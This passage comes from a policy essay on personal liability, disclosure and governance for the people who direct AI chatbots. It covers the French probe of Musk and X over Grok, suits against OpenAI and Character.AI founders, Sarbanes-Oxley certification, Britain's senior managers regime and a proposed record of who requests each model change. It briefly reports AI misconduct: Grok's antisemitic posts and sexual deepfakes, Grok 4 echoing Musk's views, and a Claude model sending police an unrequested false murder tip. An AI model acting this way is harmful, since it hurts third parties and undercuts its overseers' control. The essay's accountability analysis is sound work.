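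xAI had blamed unnamed employees for two of Grok's failures, whereas the prosecutors started with the people in charge. Their description of Musk fits what is known of X, where Yaccarino held the top job and Musk went on leading product development. They would hardly need the label for xAI, which Musk ran openly.

Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026) reports that the April 20 interviews with Musk and Yaccarino were voluntary. Prosecutors described them as a chance for the two executives to explain their position and any changes they planned to make. In Bovens's terms, prosecutors had offered Musk a forum. Neither executive attended, and they faced no consequences at the time.

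On May 6, prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which hands the case to investigating judges. These judges gather evidence for and against the suspects and decide whether to send anyone to trial. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, xAI and its holding company, under formal investigation. If any of them do not answer a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation. The nine suspected offences include complicity in possessing sexual images of children, distributing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, and denying crimes against humanity through Grok. Several others concern X's handling of data.

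*Formal investigation* is a stage of French criminal procedure that requires serious or consistent evidence that a person took part in an offence. It gives suspects access to the case file and can end without a trial. As of late August, Musk had apparently not reached that stage. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, calls for him to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out on September 2. There appears to have been no announcement since then that the judges have agreed.

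Musk and X deny wrongdoing. X called the allegations "baseless" and the February search "staged," and Musk called the search a "political attack." In 2025, X had said it would not comply with French demands for access to its recommendation algorithm and live data on users' posts. After the May announcement, Musk posted a one-line insult in French, according to AFP's *Musk rants at French prosecutors probing his X platform* (2026).

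The complaint that the case is political has better support than Musk offered. A lawmaker from the president's party helped start the case, and a prosecutor who publishes a book about her fight with a suspect is easier to accuse of having a personal interest in winning. But Grok's posts were public, and a French prosecutor would have had reason to investigate them no matter who owned the company.

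Musk's role is much less clear. According to Quartz (2026), the case includes allegations that Musk and X knew people were using Grok to produce Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Knowledge matters because French law generally requires an accomplice to have helped knowingly. Musk certainly knew about the sexual images by early January, since he was posting about them. Prosecutors would also want to show what he knew before then and whether he kept the tool running anyway. Former staff members' accounts that he had heard objections would help, if those people were willing to testify.

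In March, the prosecutors suggested to the US Justice Department and the SEC that somebody might have orchestrated the deepfake scandal to raise the value of X and xAI before the June listing. Grok did gain users quickly during the scandal. But SpaceX warned investors in April that it could lose access to some markets because of the resulting investigations, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Nobody has published evidence that anyone planned the scandal, and it is more plausible that xAI wanted more users and tolerated the risk.

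The case against Yaccarino is different because she left X in July 2025, months before Grok's posts about Auschwitz and the flood of sexual images. She can hardly answer for those, whatever her duties as de jure manager. The inquiry also covers X's algorithm and its handling of data, some of which dates from her time there, but the May announcement does not match offences to people. The judges will have to do that before anyone can fairly assess the request against her.

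### What France can do about someone who stays away

Much of the evidence about who directed Grok is presumably in the United States, on company servers and employees' phones. French investigators therefore need American help, which the Justice Department has reportedly refused. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on a letter in which the department accused France of trying to regulate a social media platform through prosecution. Musk welcomed the report, writing that "this needs to stop."

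Extraditing Musk would be harder still. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and denying the Holocaust is legal in the United States. Sexual images of children are illegal in both, but the American government won't even share documents, so it is unlikely to extradite one of its richest citizens.

French courts can still try him in his absence, and a European arrest warrant would make it difficult for him to visit most of the European Union. Brousse also led the investigation in which police arrested another founder, Pavel Durov of the messaging app Telegram, as he got off a plane near Paris in August 2024. Durov denies the allegations, which include complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions. At the time, prosecutors said the most serious charge carried up to ten years in prison and a €500,000 fine.

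Telegram had been ignoring French investigators' requests for information. Within a month of Durov's arrest, it announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The timing strongly suggests that the arrest led the company to change its policy after years of letters had failed to. The change does not show that Durov was guilty, and a government could use the same pressure to make a company do something it should refuse to do.

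Durov is a French citizen who flew to France, while Musk can run his companies without ever going there. For now, France has more influence over the companies, which want to keep French users and advertisers, than over Musk, whom it has identified as their manager.

### Whom American plaintiffs name

The main American suits over harm from chatbots differ in whether they name a person at all.

| Suit | People named | Ruling on the personal claim | Outcome |
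|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2024 | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | No decision on whether they were liable | Settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, 2025 | Sam Altman | None by the end of 2025 | Undecided at the end of 2025 |
| Virginia and Oregon against Musk's companies, 2026 | None, according to press reports | Does not apply | Filed November 23, 2026 |

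Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They say ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claim against Altman concerns GPT-4o's original release in May 2024, not the later update that made the model flatter users, which came two weeks after Adam died. They allege that Altman moved the launch up to get ahead of a Google event, that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

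The Raines' allegation that Altman cut tests short is a textbook claim of personal participation, because it identifies a decision, a date and people who objected. Altman or his designate also has the formal right to decide on a release at OpenAI, so the same person holds both real and formal authority. Causation is harder to establish. The Raines would have to show that the tests would have found the problem if they had not been cut short, and that OpenAI would then have fixed it. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

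Megan Garcia made a broader allegation in her suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot made by Character.AI (legally Character Technologies). Shazeer and De Freitas had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it. Garcia alleged that they left to start a company that could release such a product, knowing it was dangerous. They were running Character.AI when Sewell died and returned to Google that August in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

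Many good companies begin by doing what a founder's former employer thought too risky, so that fact alone proves little. The claim would have been stronger with evidence that either founder had rejected a particular safeguard for children. The founders objected that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. In May 2025, the judge let most of the suit proceed and allowed Garcia to gather evidence on jurisdiction. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. No court decided whether the founders were liable, and the public doesn't know whether they paid any of the money themselves.

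Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows why a plaintiff might name a founder as a defendant. The company announced it in October 2026, and in early December a buyer won its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not against other defendants. A family with a new claim might therefore get little from the company, while its founders could still pay.

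SpaceX can afford to pay people harmed by Grok, so suing Musk as well would add little compensation and a lot of delay. That may be one reason Virginia and Oregon, which brought the first state suits over Grok's sexual images, appear to have left him out. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) lists several Musk companies and subsidiaries as defendants, including SpaceX and X Corp. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) adds SpaceX Super Intelligence, the former xAI. Neither article names an individual defendant.

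Musk is nevertheless central to Virginia's account. According to The Record, the state alleges that he led a decision to build a strategy on sexual content so that Grok would stand out and make money. Virginia also cites Grok's published instructions, which included "assume good intent" and a statement that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The instructions are strong evidence against the companies because anyone can read them, but weaker evidence about Musk because the suit apparently doesn't identify who wrote or approved them.

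Both states draw heavily on investigative journalism, so much of what they allege was already public. The interesting evidence may come later, if a court makes SpaceX hand over internal messages. A settlement before then would leave Musk's role about as uncertain as it is now.

The states are suing under consumer protection law, which is mostly about whether a business misled its customers. Virginia says X made false or misleading statements in January about stopping Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, because users could still make such edits through a separate app and website. A claim like this could in principle reach an executive who personally made a misleading statement, without proof that the executive had designed anything.

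Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and will have to prove the number of violations at trial. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's office, refers to millions of Virginians with X accounts. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, a generous count, the penalty would be $2.5 billion, or about 0.12 percent of SpaceX's market value in August 2026. Musk would bear around $1 billion of it through his stake, and the other shareholders the rest. The company had warned shareholders by disclosing in October that Virginia might sue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes*.

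### Orders that stay with an executive

A regulator can also impose legal obligations on a named executive without sending anyone to prison. In 2020, a hacker stole personal information on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an American alcohol delivery service. The FTC said that Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about security problems for two years. It also said that Rellas had hired senior executives for other parts of the business but nobody to take charge of security.

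The FTC's final order of January 2023 applied to Rellas as well as Drizly. If he runs another business that collects information on more than 25,000 people, or becomes a senior officer responsible for security at one, he must make sure it has a proper security program. Uber, which had bought Drizly, closed it in 2024, but the order still applies to Rellas. Shazeer and De Freitas left Character.AI with no such public obligation.

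An order like this suits AI well because the FTC did not have to prove that Rellas wanted a breach, only that he was in charge and had neglected the problem. A similar order could require a founder to have every change to a live system prompt reviewed, at their current company and any later one. FTC commissioner Christine Wilson objected to naming Rellas. She argued that chief executives must decide what deserves their attention and that the agency was substituting its judgment for theirs. Her concern is fair for a small company with many problems, but less convincing once a company has had the same failure twice.

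Musk has already been subject to a personal order over his posts about Tesla. In 2018 he wrote that he had "funding secured" to take the company private, and the SEC sued him for misleading investors. Under the settlement, Musk paid $20 million, gave up the chairmanship for at least three years and agreed to have lawyers approve some of his posts in advance, but he remained chief executive. He later tried to end the approval requirement and lost. The SEC could pursue him personally because he had published the allegedly misleading statement himself, so it didn't have to work out who gave the instruction.

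The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would instead make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer. This would make it easier to compensate someone harmed by an agent's unrequested action, such as the false murder tip a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the injured person would not have to identify the engineer who failed to forbid it. But a developer is normally a company, so the founder would pay mainly through their shares, and the bill would do little to establish who made the decision.

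### Objections to personal liability

The prospect of prison or a ruinous judgment could deter good people from taking necessary jobs. It may most deter those offered impressive titles with little power. If the law punished whoever held the title, someone asked to be head of safety at a company whose founder ignores safety staff would be wise to refuse. The defense of powerlessness in *Park* helps, but few people would take a job on the understanding that they could later argue to a jury that they had been powerless.

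Prosecutors have used the doctrine sparingly, so it is only weak evidence of its harmlessness that food companies have had no obvious trouble finding presidents since 1975. But founders are harder to scare away than hired managers because they have far more to gain from staying. Liability based on real authority should therefore drive away fewer useful people than liability based on title. It might even make a safety job more attractive, because the person holding it could point out to the founder that the founder would be answerable.

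Personal liability also gives people a reason not to write things down. This risk is greatest when liability depends on personal participation, because a founder who can be sued for giving an order has a reason to give it by phone. Executives have much less reason to avoid records under the doctrine in *Park*, since the prosecution doesn't need a written order and the executive may want to prove that they tried to fix the problem. Lawmakers who worry about missing records should therefore prefer to punish a failure to prevent harm, at least where the harm is serious and the executive had a warning. Musk has so far announced changes to Grok on social media even though this leaves evidence.

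The three dissenting justices in *Park* objected that the jury could have convicted Park because of his position, without finding that he had even been negligent. This is the most serious objection, and it applies especially to founders, because voting control is easy to prove. If the power to prevent a bad edit were enough for a conviction, the law would treat a founder who ordered the edit no more harshly than one who knew nothing about it.

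A fairer law would also require a warning, or an earlier failure of the same kind, before holding the founder responsible for what staff do next. Under that rule, nobody could blame Musk for the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt on the known facts. The May edit would at least call for an explanation of who had been told to secure the prompt and whether they had the means to do it. British banking rules partly address this problem by assigning responsibilities to named managers in advance. Without something similar, a prosecutor has to work out afterward who was responsible, relying on the recollections of people who may all want to avoid that responsibility.

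## Disclosure that links a decision to a person

A company could record who was responsible for each model change when it made the change, so that it wouldn't have to rely on recollections later. It could then disclose what changed, why, who asked for it and who approved it. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery explained only what had changed and why, which helps engineers avoid repeating a mistake. Outsiders also need the names to find out who had the power to decide. The approver has the formal power, but the person who asked may have the real power, especially if staff never refuse that person.

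### What xAI published

After the "white genocide" edit of May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where programmers share code and its history. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), although Neowin called xAI's move a first for a frontier AI company. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has experts grade companies' safety practices for the index.

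xAI published a lot at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok bot on X and a feature that explains posts. It found no published prompts for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Outsiders could follow some of the edits made during the July 2025 scandal, and anyone can compare the dates of those edits with Musk's posts. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8 that users had spotted the instruction about media bias. The edits reproduced in *Who Controls the Conversation?* show that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on July 9, by the repository's dates, and added a similar permission on July 12. On July 15 it removed a line that had made Grok "okay with vulgarity."

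xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an instruction telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he could not find that line in any published version of the prompt. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested that it publish them automatically whenever they went live.

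Updates also became rare. A snapshot of xAI's GitHub page from late October 2025 shows that the prompts had last changed on September 2. The institute's 2026 index, whose survey ran until June 3, 2026, gives December 2025 as the latest update. The months between those dates include most of the scandal over sexualized images. xAI had previously edited Grok's prompts repeatedly in one week, so it seems unlikely that they stayed the same for five months. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. In July, xAI released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, but Willison noted that it came as a single upload, so readers could not see earlier changes.

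Anthropic's archive is better kept but also incomplete. It leaves out descriptions of the tools Claude can use and does not cover the versions other companies build on. *Configuration, Not Conscience* compared five published Anthropic prompts with leaked copies and found an average overlap of 76 percent, but only 38 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the difference may come from errors in the leaks.

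Even a complete prompt history would miss changes made through training. *Make The Prompt Public*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that publishing prompts exposes the quickest abuses, because training takes too long to suit "the passing whims of an impulsive CEO." A patient chief executive could still slant the model through training. The group therefore also wants companies to publish model specifications, which describe how they intend their models to behave.

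A model may follow its founder's views without anyone asking it to. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what Musk or the company had said and align its answer with that. According to Willison (2025), xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis. The published edit documents the fix, but looking for an order from Musk would not have revealed the cause.

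A public prompt history shows which account uploaded each new text and when. That account may belong to whoever copies files to GitHub, and the history won't show who wrote the text or who asked for it.

### What current rules require

Lawmakers have mostly required AI companies to disclose their safety procedures. The table shows how little this reveals about an ordinary model change.

| Source of the duty | What changed | Why | Who approved it | Who asked for it |
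|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier models | Not for each change | General governance practices | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Not for each change | General governance practices | No |
| EU code of practice | System prompt and intended behavior, for regulators | Principles and their priority | Roles responsible for systemic risk | No |
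| US securities filings | Only if important to investors | Only if important to investors | Executives certify the filing, not the change | No |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the framework must include internal governance practices to make sure the company follows it. A company can meet that requirement without naming the person who can edit a live prompt.

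Companies may not be making even the disclosures the law requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the allegation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the group later argued that xAI may also have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report.

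New York's legislature came closer to requiring companies to name who is responsible. The version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 told large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for complying with their safety protocols. Amendments then made the law more like California's. The amended law requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but an offensive chatbot reply would not usually count as one.

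The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has the clearest terms on responsibility. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define who oversees systemic risks, who manages them and who checks that work, from the board down to operational teams. They must also give those people enough money, staff and information. xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code. The code mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so it might not cover an individual abusive prompt. Companies also give most of the detail to regulators rather than the public.

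American securities law requires a listed company to announce a chief executive's departure within four business days, but not an engineer's. Since late 2023, companies have also had to identify in their annual reports the managers or committees responsible for cybersecurity risk. Regulators could require the same disclosure for a model's behavior. SpaceX's prospectus does not appear to identify who approves changes to Grok, and Anthropic's is similarly unclear about who approves releases.

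The companies' safety frameworks are not much clearer. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said xAI's framework lacked "a defined decision-making authority" and criticized Google DeepMind for a similar gap. Anthropic's framework does create a Responsible Scaling Officer, so outsiders at least know which office to ask.

### Signing for the accounts

In 2002, after huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign each quarterly and annual report personally. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important false statement and presents the company's finances fairly.

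An executive who knows nothing could honestly sign that much, so the act also makes both executives certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have designed those controls to bring them important information, and have recently evaluated them. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with an important role in them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an executive must vouch for the system that determines *E*, the chance of finding out.

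An executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is willful, the maximums rise to twenty years and $5 million. A separate provision lets the SEC recover bonuses and profits from stock sales from the chief executive and chief financial officer if the company has to correct its financial reports because of misconduct, even if someone else committed it.

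Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. In August 2002, the finance chief, Weston Smith, resisted signing false accounts but eventually signed. He went to the authorities the following March. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against Scrushy, but a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Four years later, in a derivative suit with a lower standard of proof, a judge ordered Scrushy to pay $2.88 billion.

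Having to sign put Smith at personal risk, which helped expose the fraud. But the signature could not prove what Scrushy, the founder, knew, and only his subordinates went to prison for the fraud.

Prosecutors have rarely used the criminal provision since. The SEC first settled with an individual under the repayment provision in December 2007, more than five years after the act passed. In 2009 it first used the provision against an executive it did not accuse of wrongdoing, Maynard Jenkins of the car parts retailer CSK Auto. He later agreed to repay $2.8 million.

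Research on the act's effects is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied a similar certification that the SEC ordered in 2002 and found no sign that investors learned anything from it. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the act companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but their real activities more, for example by cutting research spending to raise a quarter's profit. Other reforms and heavy publicity arrived at the same time, so certification may not explain either change. An AI company whose executives had to certify its prompts might likewise make controversial changes through training instead.

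Elon Musk and Dario Amodei now have to certify their companies' financial reports, but they do not certify how Grok or Claude behaves or who changed that behavior. Regulators can require personal certification for more than financial reports. Under Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC, Mark Zuckerberg has had to certify the company's compliance with a privacy program.

### Naming the responsible manager in advance

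Britain designed its *senior managers regime* after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that top bankers escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making." The regime applied to banks from March 2016 and later to insurers and most other financial firms.

Regulators must approve each senior manager before that person starts. The bank gives the regulators a statement of what each manager is responsible for and a map of how the responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up who was responsible for that part of the business. They can penalize that manager for failing to take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.

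Parliament originally intended managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect. Regulators therefore have to prove that a manager did not take such steps. This is fairer to managers, but it weakens the threat of enforcement because the manager usually knows more than the regulator about what happened.

In the regime's first seven years, regulators appear to have fined only two senior managers for how they did their jobs at a bank. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as a whistleblower's complaint, but he kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances without checking them well enough when TSB moved its customers to a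 new computer system in 2018. Many customers could not use their accounts properly after the move.

Abarca was responsible for the supplier and could have asked more questions, so he deserved some of the blame. But an independent review had also criticized TSB's board, and the regulators fined neither the directors nor the chief executive. Naming the people responsible in advance does not guarantee that regulators will penalize the most senior ones.

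Fines are a poor measure of whether a rule makes people careful. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the banking supervisor, about 95 percent of surveyed firms said the regime was improving individual behavior. This is only modest evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. The regime is also expensive, and in 2025 the British government proposed halving its administrative burden.

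At an AI company, a statement of responsibilities might read, "Decides who can change the live system prompt, and makes sure that a second person reviews every change." If xAI had had such a statement, everyone there would have known after the first Grok edit in February 2025 whose job it was to prevent another.

The statement could still identify the wrong person if a founder regularly overruled the manager it named. British rules partly deal with this by requiring approval for people at a parent company who have significant influence over how the bank is run. A similar category could cover a founder who held no office at the AI subsidiary. But a list of responsibilities drawn up in advance cannot show who asked for a particular change, so the company also needs a record made at the time.

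### A record of each decision

A company could keep a short decision record for every release of a public model and every change that affects the model's refusals, opinions, safeguards or training reward. The table shows the entry for the invented case if the founder had phoned the manager at midnight.

| Field | What staff enter | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The old and new text, or the altered data, reward or setting, and who made it | The engineer added a line telling the chatbot not to hold back |
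| Requester | Whoever first asked, everyone who passed the request on, and how they did so | The founder, by phone to the manager; the manager, by message to the engineer |
| Approver | The person who had the authority to refuse and agreed | Nobody |
| Objections | Each objection in the objector's own words, and the reply | The engineer wrote, "This could make it say anything"; no reply |
| Tests | Tests run, their results and any that staff skipped | None |
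| Time | When someone requested, approved and published the change | Requested at 12:05 a.m., published at 1:40 a.m., never approved |

An empty approver field should normally prevent publication. In an emergency, staff could publish first and complete the entry within a day. If the engineer's account could bypass the block, investigators could use the record to find whoever had set the account's permissions.

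The requester field is the most important one and the hardest to fill in honestly. The engineer knows only that the manager sent a message, so the manager would have to add the call. The system would then send the entry to the founder, who would have two working days to confirm or correct it. If the founder did not reply, the record would show that.

Disclosure would also protect a founder from a manager who claims the founder's backing to win an argument. If Zuckerberg did not refuse parental controls for Meta's chatbots, a prompt notice would have let him deny it long before New Mexico sued.

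Staff should also be able to enter "nobody asked" and say what prompted them. If the founder had only complained online, the manager would link to the post. A series of such entries would show that staff were treating the founder's posts as instructions, though a single entry would prove little.

The founder and the manager might agree to leave out the call, which would make the engineer's entry honest but incomplete. Phone records might show that the two had spoken but not what they said. To make such an omission riskier, the company could borrow from Sarbanes-Oxley and have the founder certify every quarter that they had disclosed all their requests for model changes. A false certificate would be a separate wrong, and easier to prove than an intention to make the chatbot abusive. The requirement would have little effect without a legal penalty for false certificates.

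The person who keeps the record should work outside the product team and report to the board's audit committee, which must be independent even at a controlled company. Each day, an outside auditor should receive a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The auditor could then detect a rewritten entry without reading every prompt.

People need different parts of the record at different times:

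- Staff working on the model should see entries immediately, so that a colleague can object.
- The audit committee should get a summary every quarter and the full entry within a day of a serious failure.
- A regulator investigating a failure should be able to demand the full record, and courts should be able to order its disclosure to people who sue.
- The public should see the new prompt on the day it goes live. Within 15 days of a serious failure, the company should publish the job titles of the requester and approver, and their names if they are directors or senior executives.

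Giving entries to the audit committee might also help shareholders, because a report the committee has considered is more likely than a chat message to count as a formal document they can inspect under Delaware law.

The paperwork need not be burdensome. In mid-2026, Anthropic's archive listed one to four updates for each Claude model. Other products change more often, and training involves many small choices, but software can record the text, time and test results for each change. The person making the change would mainly need to write down who asked for it.

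### Whistleblowers as a check on false records

An auditor can tell whether someone altered an entry, but not whether the entry was false from the start. The company depends on people who know about the missing phone call to reveal that. The AI Futures Project similarly relies on whistleblowers to catch a company that publishes one specification and secretly trains its model on another.

SB 53 protects some of these people, namely employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. They must also share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses. That exception would keep a founder from seeing a complaint about him, though the other directors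 might still owe their seats to him.

But the engineer and the manager in the invented case might not qualify, because their jobs are not about catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors from the protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure reporting channel but finds the protections inadequate. Older California law protects employees more generally when they report violations of law, according to the summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. That may not help someone who reports a false decision record unless falsifying the record is illegal.

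Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. If SpaceX told investors that an employee had acted alone when its executives knew otherwise, a whistleblower who reported this to the SEC might receive a large award. A false entry that never reached investors would be harder to pursue.

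Companies' own policies often fail when a complaint is about a founder. The Future of Life Institute scored companies out of ten on whether they offered a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors. OpenAI and Google got ten, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI got zero. Anthropic still had the best overall score, 5.7, and was the only one with a full anonymous channel that let investigators reply. xAI scored 1.0 overall. No company monitored for retaliation after an investigation ended.

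These scores cover written policies, which may not match what happens in practice. Meta scored 4.7 overall, but it obtained an arbitration ruling that forbids Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The ruling enforces a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. Her case will probably influence employees deciding whether to report a missing phone call more than the policy will. A law requiring decision records should therefore protect anyone who reports a false entry, including contractors and former staff, and override agreements that would silence them.

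### Secrets, security and paperwork

Companies may object that a decision record would expose trade secrets. xAI has sued to block a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains the company's two main arguments, that the law takes xAI's trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First.

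Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes supporters of the law who think xAI will probably lose, but who warn that disclosure laws in three states could be threatened if xAI wins. The company has published SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) in Europe, so it can evidently disclose something about its training data and stay in business. A training reward may be a real secret, so only regulators and courts should see that part of a record, but a competitor would probably gain little from knowing that the founder had asked for a change.

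Publishing prompts can also help people get around a model's safeguards. The AI Futures Project would let companies black out dangerous passages if they explained why and had outside experts vouch for the hidden text. Publishing the names in a record could help an attacker target the engineers who have access to the live prompt, so their names and account details should stay private.

Strangers might also harass an engineer named in a scandal. Publishing job titles instead of names for junior staff reduces this risk, though colleagues and determined strangers may still guess who it was. The engineer should be able to see and correct the entry. Senior executives have less claim to anonymity, since they are paid to answer for the company.

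A decision record is most likely to fail because staff treat it as box-ticking, entering "product team" as the requester and "none" under objections until the record is useless. The company should reject group names, and its auditors should compare a random sample of entries with the live prompts and interview the people involved. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits of AI developers, and lawmakers could add decision records to those audits. If an auditor found two hundred changes and no objections, it would be worth asking staff whether they felt free to object.

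A founder with voting control could also abolish a record that the company had adopted voluntarily. Keeping the record would depend on a law, a regulator's order or a board power that the founder could not remove.

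## Board powers that a founder cannot undo

A board that a founder can replace cannot reliably discipline that founder. SpaceX's directors could vote to review every change to Grok, but Musk could remove five of the eight before the first review. Lasting power over him would have to come from something his votes can't change, such as a statute, a regulator's order or a charter clause that only other shareholders can amend.

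To judge such a power, it helps to ask who appoints the people who hold it, who can remove them, what the company must tell them, and what they can stop. A weakness in one of these areas can undermine the others. For example, directors whom nobody can remove achieve little if they learn about a new system prompt only from press reports.

### The 2019 order against Facebook

The best precedent is a privacy settlement. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to follow rules, lasting 20 years, for how its board and chief executive handle privacy (FTC, 2019). This resolved charges that Facebook had deceived users about their control over their data, in breach of an earlier order. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

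The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors. The board appoints them, but only on the recommendation of a separate nominating committee, whose members must also be independent. The order also required Facebook to amend its charter so that removing a member for doing the committee's work in good faith takes two-thirds of all shareholder votes. Zuckerberg had 60.8 percent of the votes at the 2026 annual meeting, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), so he would also need about 15 percent of the other shareholders' votes.

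This protects members only until the next annual meeting, when every director stands for election again and Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who wins. He therefore also decides which directors are available to sit on the nominating committee.

The rules should keep the committee well informed. Every quarter, managers must brief it on serious privacy risks, and it meets with an outside assessor, partly without managers present. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must both approve the choice, and Facebook cannot remove the assessor without the committee's consent. The assessor must test the privacy program independently and may not rely mainly on what managers assert.

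The committee has much less power to block decisions. It can reject the company's choice of assessor and of the compliance officers who run the privacy program, and only the committee can dismiss those officers. It cannot reject a product, but a warning is more likely to reach the board if the chief executive can't fire the person who delivers it.

The order also requires Zuckerberg himself to certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order in all important respects, and that the company has corrected or disclosed every serious breach it knows of. According to the FTC, a false certification would expose him to civil and criminal penalties. He may rely on his staff's own certifications, which gives him some protection if they mislead him. But he must also review a summary of the main risks that staff found in new and changed products, and how they dealt with them. In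 Aghion and Tirole's terms, the order raises *E*, his chance of becoming informed.

### The dissents and what happened next

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2019) praised it for installing "privacy guardrails at every level of the company." She later objected to naming Drizly's chief executive in an order.

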